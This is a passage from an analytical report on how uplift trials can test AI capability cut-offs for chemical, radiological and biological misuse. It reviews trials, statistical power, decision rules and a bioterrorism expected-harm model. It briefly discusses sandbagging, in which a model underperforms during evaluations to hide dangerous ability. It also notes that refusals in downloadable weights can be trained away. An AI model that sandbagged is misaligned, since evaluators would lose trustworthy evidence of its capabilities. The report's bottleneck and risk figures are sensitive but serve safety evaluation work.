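| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not applicable |

The model gave expert-level instruction about as often in the chemical domain as in the radiological domain, but it produced material uplift only in the radiological domain. If Amazon had set its threshold at expert-level instruction, the model would have exceeded it in all four domains. Three of those results would have been false positives, if the rule for material uplift is right. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction no longer distinguishes between domains.

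The rule for material uplift is strict, however, and could miss real uplift. People who revised their chemical plans with the model improved some operational parts, but this did not count as material uplift because people who wrote plans from scratch with the model showed no such gain. A real attacker might well start with a plan and want help improving it.

The revisionist comparison may also overstate the model's effect. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having four more hours. The extra time alone could not have produced the radiological result, because the rule requires a gain in both comparisons and Gupta and colleagues found the clearest radiological gains in plans written from scratch.

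The reliability criterion is harder to defend, although it has a stated basis, unlike many cut-offs. The 55% required for chemical weapons comes from 214 cases of actual use among 387 known plots, and the 7% for radiological weapons from three among 42. But the criterion compares experts' guesses about plans with what real plotters achieved, so overly generous graders could lift any model above the threshold. The required level also varies greatly between domains. The radiological plans reached 23%, more than three times the level required, but would have fallen short of the 26% required for biology.

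The researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. In response, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at that problem and updated its content filters. When Amazon repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the criteria.

### Beam against another available model

Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran a small planning trial comparing it with Kimi K3, a model already available to download. Ten people with no scientific education used each model. Each person had five hours to write a laboratory plan for making a dangerous virus, using only the assigned model. An expert marked the plans on 14 weighted points, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the stages in the right order.

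The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Almost all of this difference came from one person, who scored 56 with Kimi K3. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. The median was zero in both groups. Reflection AI accepts that the trial was too small for statistical significance, but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial can't fully support that conclusion, because no group worked with only the internet. Most novices made no progress with either model under these conditions, but one got quite far, and a developer worried about rare attackers can't dismiss that person as an outlier.

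The low scores may also partly reflect Beam refusing some participants' requests. On a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused about 65% of the time and Kimi K3 no more than 36%. This matters for a model with downloadable weights, because a user could train the refusals away.

Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a suitable way to test whether Beam adds to the risk from comparable models, which is the narrower question behind Reflection AI's "Limited" rating. The result is better evidence for that rating than for any general claim about what such models can do.

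### Biology tasks on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured the largest gains, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between having language models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, mostly one each, either with models or without. Those with models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

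Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself increased roughly 3.4-fold, from about 5% to over 17%. The 4.16× figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 2.53×, which is a ratio of average marks.

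The gain is large on either measure. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models, while the expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three task sets that had an expert baseline. These results support the reasoning behind Anthropic's VCT cut-off, at least for written answers.

Much of what the trial measured may still be the model's own ability. When models were also tested alone, the best one usually outscored the novices using models. On a molecular biology test, for instance, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models 25.3%. About 80% of the assisted participants said a model had given them direct answers to key questions, and Zhang and colleagues think many responses contained text the model had written. People who copy a correct answer get the mark without having learned how to do anything, and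 they can't do laboratory work by copying answers.

The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models averaged about 45% accuracy and those without averaged about 35%.

The models gave no advantage on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem. Participants scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the problem, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the paper. If so, much of a model's value to a novice may come from finding the right information, and uplift will look larger when the control group has to search for everything.

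The models in this trial still had their ordinary safeguards, but these seem to have done little to hinder participants. About 90% of the participants with access to the models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

### Laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Active Site trial. The forecasters had expected the trial to show much more uplift than it did. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' laboratory experience in the relevant techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous answers.

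All participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then set a goal for each task but gave no methods, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

The preregistered main endpoint was completing all three core tasks. The success rate was 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with models greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

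The interval is wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. How much a developer can conclude from such a result depends on how large an effect matters for its threshold.

The models seem to have helped most with cell culture, where 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This is encouraging evidence of an effect, but the second analysis leaves out people who gave up, and cell culture gave the best result of several tasks.

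After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85% probability that the models help at least a little. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result would have had with more successes, because the researchers chose the method after the trial and because it assumes that the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others.

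The assisted group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones and is counted at each. Still, it suggests that the models helped people start tasks and get further with them, even if they didn't help people finish.

Participants with models may have finished no more often than the others partly because the models frequently recommended the wrong materials on the cloning task. These participants submitted their first requests sooner, but got them right no more often. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without came to believe a model would have helped them more.

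Some of the problem may lie with the users. Forty per cent of the assisted group never uploaded a photograph to the model. But those who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so more use alone probably wouldn't have changed much. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next, which fits the overconfidence Zhang and colleagues saw.

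The trial's result could be misleading in either direction. A real attacker would have to find equipment and materials, which the researchers supplied, and would have to join the tasks together. But an attacker could also study at home, which the participants were not allowed to do, and might be more skilled at using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design, and they registered the endpoint in advance, which also protects against interference.

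### Small laboratory pilots

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison of ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task was a common procedure that takes about three days. Three of the five with o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without o1.

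Even if o1 made no difference, the o1 group would lead by at least this much about a quarter of the time by chance. Romero-Severson and colleagues give conflicting results for the second attempt. They report that four people with o1 and three without had succeeded by then, but also that only one more person in the control group succeeded on that attempt, which would bring its total to two, not three. Experts had also helped participants who were stuck, so the final figures don't show what either group could do without that help.

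The researchers think that trials of this kind should stop aiming for statistical significance and concentrate on how people use the model. Some of their observations are more informative than the scores. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Such observations help explain why models fail to help novices, but a developer can't use them to set a numerical cut-off.

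Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no evidence of uplift. All participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

The larger trial gives that idea mixed support. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult for that reason, but only 6.6% completed the core sequence. People may be able to learn basic technique from videos but still find a long chain of different tasks very hard.

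All three laboratory trials had trouble with the difficulty of their tasks. If nearly everyone can do a task without a model, as in Anthropic's pilot, the model can barely raise the success rate. If almost nobody can do it even with a model, as with the core sequence, there are too few successes to compare. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that few or none of the control group can complete, but Hong and colleagues' experience suggests that a reasonable number of people with the model also need to succeed at it.

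### The results side by side

The control group used the internet or an ordinary search engine in every trial in this table except Reflection AI's. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Trial | Participants | Model | Endpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 15 teams | Models of summer 2023 | Written plan | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
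| Anthropic, novices | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4 | Written plan | 2.53× average mark |
| Anthropic, experts | People with PhDs | Includes Claude Opus 4.5 | Written virology exercise | 1.82× and 1.97× |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 teams | Unnamed, before release | Written plan | Material uplift in one domain of four |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Beam against Kimi K3 | Written plan | Averages of 0.4 and 6.6; both medians zero |
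| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several from 2025 | Computer tasks | About 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Anthropic, laboratory | 8 people | A version of Claude | Basic procedures | No evidence of uplift |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | o1 | Three-day procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several from mid-2025 | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% against 6.6%; ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

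Models may help novices a lot with computer tasks but hardly at all in the laboratory. The best evidence for this comes from comparing Zhang and colleagues' trial with Hong and colleagues', because both tested novices against an internet-only group and used models of roughly the same generation. The odds ratio was 4.16 for computer tasks. The same calculation gives about 1.8 for cell culture, the laboratory task where models seemed to help most, and about 0.8 for the core sequence.

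The planning trials don't fully fit this pattern. Anthropic's novices did much better on a biological plan when they had a model, but Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology with a far larger group. Anthropic gave people up to two days instead of six hours, used a different model and marked the plans differently, and any of these could explain the difference. Small trials are also more likely to produce large ratios by chance. The trials differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference matters.

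The data support the view that a high score on a written test, whether by a model or by a person using one, is weak evidence that a novice could carry out the work. They don't give a rate for converting one into the other, so the rise from 5% to 17% on computer tasks can't be used to calculate how many more people would succeed in a laboratory.

The laboratory trials in the table also tested models from 2025 or earlier. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer of the mistakes that held their participants back. Reflection AI says it has started laboratory trials of more capable models.

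## How can a cut-off be tested against an uplift trial?

To find out whether a cut-off is in the right place, a developer needs to know how much people gain from models with different scores on the cheap test. The ideal study would run the test on several models from both sides of the cut-off, then give each model to a separate group of people in an uplift trial with one control group. This resembles the contrasting-groups method, except that it uses participants' results instead of specialists' judgements.

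### Models on both sides of the cut-off

Here are some invented results for the 100-point benchmark with its cut-off at 50. Before the trial, the developer set 2× as the smallest uplift that matters. It recruited 180 people, 30 for each model and 30 for the control group.

| Model | Benchmark score | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 1.0× | 0.8–1.3 |
| B | 48 | 1.1× | 0.9–1.4 |
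| C | 58 | 1.3× | 1.0–1.6 |
| D | 68 | 1.5× | 1.2–1.9 |
| E | 80 | 2.7× | 2.2–3.3 |

The intervals for models A to D lie entirely below 2×, and the interval for model E lies entirely above it, so uplift that matters begins between scores of 68 and 80. Models C and D passed the cut-off but gave less than 2× uplift, so they are false alarms.

The cut-off is still not too conservative. Subtracting the 25-point safety margin worked out earlier from 68 and 80 gives a cut-off between 43 and 55. But if model E had also stayed below 2×, and uplift that matters had begun only between 80 and 90, the range would be 55 to 65, and the developer would have good reason to raise the cut-off.

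A trial can reveal false alarms among models above the cut-off and misses among those below it. The developer also needs to test at least one model that clearly helps people enough to matter. Without model E, the developer would know only that danger begins somewhere above 68.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose fitting a regression that predicts uplift from several benchmark scores. Developers would use it to estimate each new model's uplift, and would run human trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted uplift passes a set level. This would save a lot of money, but it needs results from many models, because each benchmark adds another coefficient to estimate. The predictions would also be least reliable for models that outscore all earlier ones, and those are the models for which the developer most needs a reliable estimate.

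They also recommend testing each model alone on the same tasks, which takes little effort and would show whether people are using the model's full capability. If a model scores 80% alone and novices using it score 30%, more skilled users could probably do much better, and a cut-off based on the novices' results may be too high.

### How far existing data fall short

Anthropic's trials come closest to this design because they tested several models on the same task. For the virology exercise with experts, Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 1.32× for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82× for Opus 4 and 1.97× for Opus 4.5.

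But these models don't fall on both sides of Anthropic's published cut-offs. All three models in the novice trial were above the VCT cut-off. Every Claude model with a published result on the 33 knowledge questions was below the cut-off for that test. The data therefore can't show where uplift begins on either test.

The ratios also depend heavily on the marking. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a ratio of 2.1× from the Sonnet 3.7 system card, which fell to 1.53× when Deloitte regraded the results with its new rubric. That drop is bigger than the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

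In the Active Site laboratory trial, participants could switch between models from three companies, and Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the result can't be matched to a single benchmark score. The trial is still useful evidence about models above a cut-off, because the researchers chose the models partly for their VCT performance, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, had scored about twice Anthropic's cut-off. Nobody has run a comparable laboratory trial with models that score below that cut-off.

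The study would be easier in cyber, where a model can attempt much of an attack without human participants. A developer could test many models, weak and strong, on the simulated 32-step corporate network attack whose results Anterola and colleagues use. They caution that these results do not directly estimate success in real attacks. For biology, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

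### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

If a model exceeds a cut-off but a trial finds no significant uplift, that is weak evidence that the cut-off is too conservative. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the model made no difference. In a small trial, few results are surprising enough to reject that assumption, even if it is false. Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, would probably have found no significant difference even if the models had doubled the odds of success.

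Four of the nine trials in Vaccaro and colleagues' review reported only that the difference was not significant, without giving the figures, so readers can't tell whether those trials found no uplift or were too small to find any. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares this to early drug approvals, in which the absence of harm in small trials was taken as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, regulators began to require trials large enough to detect harm.

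Medical researchers test claims of this kind with non-inferiority trials, which are designed to show that a new treatment is not worse than the usual one by more than a stated amount. To adapt this method to misuse, a developer would choose the smallest uplift that matters, then run the trial and check whether the whole 95% interval for uplift lies below that level. If it does, the trial is good evidence that the model doesn't help people that much, but if the interval includes the level, the question remains open.

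Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check that an effect is neither too large nor too small. For misuse, only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a danger.

Researchers have to choose the level before they see the data. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* says that drug researchers must justify it from existing literature or its importance to patients. Misuse researchers have less evidence to base it on. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest 5× as an example of an effect large enough to matter, but they don't derive it from any estimate of harm. Hong and colleagues' trial was large enough to detect a 5× effect, since a 95% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 33% requires just under 60 people per group.

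A level chosen in advance also guards against too much caution. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether different ways of running a model change its scores on safety benchmarks. It treated 2 percentage points as the smallest change that could plausibly affect a release decision. One method produced a change that was statistically significant but reliably smaller than 2 points. An uplift trial with very many participants could likewise find a real gain too small to matter, and a developer that treated any statistically significant uplift as dangerous would be too conservative.

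Researchers may not keep to a level they have named. According to *Methodological standards in non-inferiority AIDS trials*, most of the trials reviewed concluded that a new treatment was similar to the control, but only half of those trials had shown it.

### What the laboratory trial rules out

Hong and colleagues' combined estimate has a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which excludes a threefold gain on a typical laboratory task but not a doubling. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

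If a developer's capability threshold meant a fivefold gain in novices' success at such tasks, this result would be fair evidence that the VCT cut-off caused a false alarm for the models of mid-2025. The trial would not settle whether the alarm was false if the threshold meant a doubling. The estimate also has the weaknesses described earlier.

The gain for a whole sequence of tasks can exceed the limit on the gain per task. If three tasks were independent and an AI model doubled the chance of success at each, it would raise the chance of completing all three eightfold. Hong and colleagues' statistical model shows no sign of such compounding. It estimates a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The simpler analysis they preregistered has an upper limit of 2.62, which would mean a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 17%.

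Researchers who can't agree on the smallest uplift that matters could use an approach from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own workings. The paper reports the tightest limit that the data support, rather than testing the data against a fixed level. For the typical laboratory task, this approach gives a limit of 2.62×, which each reader can compare with the level they think matters. However, a developer that publishes only the limit hasn't committed to acting on any particular result.

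Hong and colleagues' figure of 2.62 is a ratio of success rates in a laboratory, while Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8× is a ratio of average marks for written plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly across written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. The lower laboratory figure therefore doesn't show that the models of mid-2025 were on the safe side of the cut-off. It also can't show that 2.8× was too low for written plans unless someone first shows how gains in planning relate to gains in laboratory work.

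### How many people does a trial need?

Small groups make even large ratios uncertain. Suppose each group has ten people, the control group averages 25 marks, the assisted group averages 50, and individual marks in each group have a standard deviation of 13. The ratio of the averages is 2.0×. The standard error of its logarithm is √[((13/25)² + (13/50)²)/10], or about 0.18, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.9.

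The same calculation for Claude Opus 4 gives an interval of about 1.8× to 3.6×, which includes Anthropic's cut-off of 2.8×. This assumes that the 13 points Anthropic reported are the standard deviation of individual marks and that each group had ten people.

About four-fifths of the uncertainty in the invented trial comes from the control group, because an error of a few points matters more for an average of 25 than for one of 50. Adding people to the control group therefore narrows the interval more than adding them to the assisted group. A larger control group is especially useful in a study of several models, because a control group that is unusually weak by chance will make every model's ratio too high.

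A trial would need just under 40 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true uplift of 1.5× is below 2×, and just over 60 for a 95% chance. Anthropic had 8 to 10 per group. Showing that one model helps more than another takes fewer people, because the control group's error no longer matters. If the average marks were 37.5 and 50, about 17 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

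Laboratory trials that record only success or failure need many more people when success is rare. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model and the model makes no difference, a trial would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a doubling of the success rate. If the model makes success 1.42 times as likely, it would need about 1,600. If the task were easier and 30% of the control group succeeded, 76 people per group would be enough to exclude a doubling if the model made no difference, which is almost exactly the size of Hong and colleagues' groups.

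Ratios are also unreliable when nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite in that case and would flag the model as giving people a new capability that warrants the highest scrutiny. This makes sense if the task is impossible without the model. But suppose everyone has a 6.6% chance of success with or without the model. About half of all ten-person control groups will then have no successes, and about half of all ten-person assisted groups will have at least one, so a model that doesn't help would be flagged about a quarter of the time.

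Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most laboratory studies of uplift to be too small to have real statistical power. If so, these studies may still reveal how a model helps people, but they will rarely be able to show that a cut-off is too conservative. McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to state which effects their trial was large enough to detect, so that readers can tell when a trial was too small to show this.

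### Who has to prove what?

When a trial is inconclusive, the developer's decision rule determines the verdict. The table applies two such rules to invented results, assuming that the smallest uplift that matters is 2×.

| 95% interval for uplift | Rule: add safeguards only if danger is shown | Rule: add safeguards unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.6 | No safeguards | No safeguards |
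| 1.4–2.9 | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| 2.3–3.5 | Safeguards | Safeguards |

The rules disagree only when the interval includes 2×. With ten people per group, the interval includes 2× for any observed ratio from about 1.4× to 2.8×, so for many models the result depends more on the choice of rule than on the data.

Gupta and colleagues' rule for material uplift is close to the rule that requires danger to be shown, because a measure must reach significance in two comparisons after a correction for multiple testing. A measure with an 80% chance of reaching significance in one comparison at the usual 5% level would have about a 41% chance if the correction divided that 5% among 20 measures, and about a 17% chance if it also had to pass in two independent comparisons. A model that improves several measures is more likely to be caught, since only one needs to pass, but the rule still clearly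 favours a verdict of "not crossed".

But it gives few false alarms, so when Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in the radiological domain, the finding was hard to dismiss.

For Opus 4, Anthropic used the opposite rule and added safeguards because it could not rule out the danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that developers err on the side of safety when data are limited. Under this rule, small trials favour safeguards, so a developer that wants to release a model without them has a reason to pay for a larger trial. If a developer must add safeguards only when a trial shows danger, it has a reason to keep the trial small, because a small trial will rarely show any.

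Researchers disagree about the right standard of evidence for similar reasons. Vaccaro and colleagues think that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they want a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter and only lenient corrections for multiple measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends p < 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives set bad precedents in a new field. A trial with a 95% chance of detecting an effect at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would have about a 79% chance of detecting it at p < 0.005.

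A scientist who announces that AI helps novices should have strong evidence, but a developer may reasonably add safeguards on weaker evidence. The stricter standard can favour caution if the claim under test is that a model is safe, because requiring p < 0.005 for a finding that uplift is below 2× would make it harder to clear the model.

Instead of using either rule, a developer could act on the probability that uplift is large enough to matter. As with the contrasting-groups results, safeguards are worth adding when that probability exceeds 1/(1 + w), where a miss is as bad as w false alarms. Given the 13% chance that models at least doubled success on a typical laboratory task, safeguards would be justified if a miss was more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Someone still has to decide how bad a miss is, but this approach makes that judgement explicit.

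Careless trials are more dangerous when the aim is to show that uplift is small. McCaslin and colleagues note that people in a control group may secretly use commercial AI tools after hours. This makes the two groups more alike and pushes the uplift ratio towards 1, so a badly run trial is more likely to make the model look safe. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Anyone who uses a trial to argue for a higher cut-off should report how many people in the control group used AI and whether excluding them changes the conclusions.

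### Intermediate warning levels

The wording of a capability threshold can also shift the burden of proof. If a threshold describes the ability to help someone make a complete weapon, a developer can always say that a model hasn't met it. Nobody is allowed to test the full process, so all the evidence concerns parts of it, such as knowledge, planning or a single laboratory skill. The developer needs evidence about nearly every part to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but only has to name one missing or uncertain part to conclude that it hasn't. This favours a finding of "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest.

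This can happen under Amazon's criteria because a model has to exceed all of them. In the chemical domain, the model exceeded three of the five required levels, so the overall verdict was negative.

One proposal is to keep the thresholds for complete weapons and add warning levels below them. Each level would cover one bottleneck, and the developer would define the level by something a trial can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task or how often an expert has to correct the model. The developer would also say in advance what it will do when a model reaches each level. Evidence that falls short of a complete-weapon threshold could then justify some of the safeguards.

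Developers already take such steps informally. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet it introduced protective measures in response to both. If Anthropic had set a warning level beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether the evidence called for those measures. Shanghai AI Lab's yellow lines are somewhat like such a warning level, although the lab sets them on benchmarks rather than on what people can do.

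Warning levels could easily become too conservative, because a model can remove one bottleneck while others still stop an attacker. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with AI models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the internet-only group (p = 0.02). A warning level based on how fast people learn one laboratory skill might therefore have been reached in 2025, although the models did not help people complete the whole sequence. Reaching it would be a good reason to run a larger trial, but a poor reason to restrict a model's help with ordinary biology. Each warning level also needs a defined result that would clear the warning, because otherwise it can only add restrictions.

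### From the trial to the threshold

Even a precise trial supports a higher cut-off only if its participants and conditions are close enough to those of real misuse. Critics can always say that a better model or a more skilled user would have produced more uplift. They may be right, but if this objection were enough to dismiss any trial, no evidence could show that a cut-off is too conservative. So the developer should say before the trial which differences from real misuse it will allow for, and by how much.

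The most obvious difference is the age of the models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes its results as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later comparisons. A trial of old models can still show how uplift relates to a benchmark score. If a model that scored 60 in 2025 gave people no uplift, that is some evidence that a model that scores 60 now gives none either. But the relationship can change as developers train models differently and people learn to use them better, and the trial does not measure uplift at scores higher than those of the models it tested.

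Weak elicitation makes a model look less helpful than it could be. Some of the assisted participants in Hong and colleagues' trial hardly used the models, and the novices that Zhang and colleagues tested often did worse than the models alone. A developer could give another group much more training, or software that guides them through the model's answers, and see how much their results improve. If the improvement is small, weak elicitation gives little reason to keep the cut-off low.

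Novices are also only one kind of attacker. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, while organized groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into practical capacity. States and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but even a modest improvement in their capabilities could matter more. A trial with undergraduates can test cut-offs for helping amateurs, such as those for CB-1, but it provides little evidence about cut-offs for CB-2.

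A trial's length can affect the result in either direction. The people with models learned cell culture sooner, so a shorter trial might have shown a larger ratio for that task, and a longer one might have let the control group catch up. On the harder tasks, people with models had got further by the end, and some of them might have succeeded with more time. Researchers can partly deal with this by recording when each person finishes each step, as Hong and colleagues did, instead of relying on the final count.

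Models that recognise a test may also behave differently during it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation and so hides a dangerous ability. A model that did this only on the benchmark would show high uplift at a low score, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the benchmark was a poor guide. If the model also underperformed in the trial, both results would be falsely reassuring. Months of ordinary questions from novices are probably harder to recognise as a test than a list of benchmark questions, but the developer should still check whether the model helps equally well with similar harmless tasks outside the trial.

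## How does measured uplift translate into expected harm?

Capability thresholds are about severe harm, which uplift trials do not measure. The same uplift could matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how many people would attempt an attack, what else would stop them and how much damage they would do. Risk analysts usually combine these by multiplication:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

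AI's contribution is the expected harm with the AI model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose that without AI, attackers make 100 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does 50 units of damage. Expected harm is 100 units a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 120 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm is 180 units a year, and AI contributes 80 of them. An uplift trial would measure only the 1.5× rise in the success rate. If attackers made one attempt a year instead of 100, that same rise would contribute half a unit a year.

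### Chains and alternative routes

Most attacks have several stages, and failure at any of them ends the attempt. The probability that an attack succeeds is therefore the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones.

If an attempt has four stages with success probabilities of 50%, 90%, 10% and 2%, its overall chance of success is 0.09%. If AI makes the first stage certain, the total doubles to 0.18%. At ten attempts a year, the expected rate rises from one success in about 110 years to one in about 55. Raising the last stage from 2% to 4% would also double the total, so a 2-point gain there has the same effect as a 50-point gain at the first stage. How much AI can increase the total depends on how low a stage's probability was to begin with. Making the 90% stage certain would multiply the total by only 1.1, while making the 2% stage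 certain would multiply it by 50.

Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large gains at the information-dependent stages of a biological attack may not raise the overall probability of success much if the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. This is right about the absolute probability. But doubling the chance of success at any stage still doubles the overall probability, so the argument is reassuring only if that probability was already tiny.

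Some stages have several alternative routes, and the stage fails only if every route fails. If three independent routes have a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of success, and an attacker can try them all, the chance of getting through is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 50%. Doubling the lowest chance to 20% raises the total only to 55%. Counting only the best route would give 30%, which is far too low. Anterola and colleagues think that acquisition and delivery in biology may have such alternatives, so a chain of single routes would understate the risk.

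### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, applied this approach to one scenario in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. In the scenario, one person or a group of up to five makes and releases a known virus, causing an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti leaves out states and larger groups, so he suggests treating his results as a lower bound on total biological risk.

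The table shows his central estimates. Where there are two figures, the second applies once AI has passed the tests described below. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
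| Would then overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

He also estimates a 20% chance that a release would cause an epidemic, and an average of 2.5 million deaths if it did.

The evidence for these inputs varies. Righetti estimated the number of people from American data on degrees and wealth, which he scaled up to the world. For laboratory success, he combined earlier expert estimates, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and error rates in other technical work, such as surgery. For practical obstacles, he looked at past plots. In one database, 10 of 48 lone actors who sought a biological weapon obtained one. He used less similar cases as outer limits, including plots against American presidents (2 of 32 injured the target) and elaborate heists (18 of 23 succeeded). He based the death toll on natural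 epidemics.

Expected harm also depends on how long attackers persist. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. On the survey's figures, about 85% of the STEM graduates who would succeed today are willing to work for at least six months. AI would therefore increase expected harm most by letting people succeed in three to six months, before most of them give up.

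His main scenario assumes that, in a three-month randomized trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory. It also assumes that AI helps them write attack plans that security specialists rate 7 out of 9 on average. In RAND's earlier study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5. The table below gives his results before any new safeguards, with 90% intervals in brackets.

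| | Today | With AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. If AI could also help people find new viruses, expected deaths would rise to about 52,000. He concludes that risk on this scale "demands action, but not overreaction", meaning targeted safeguards that preserve the benefits to science and medicine.

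### How much comes from the measured uplift?

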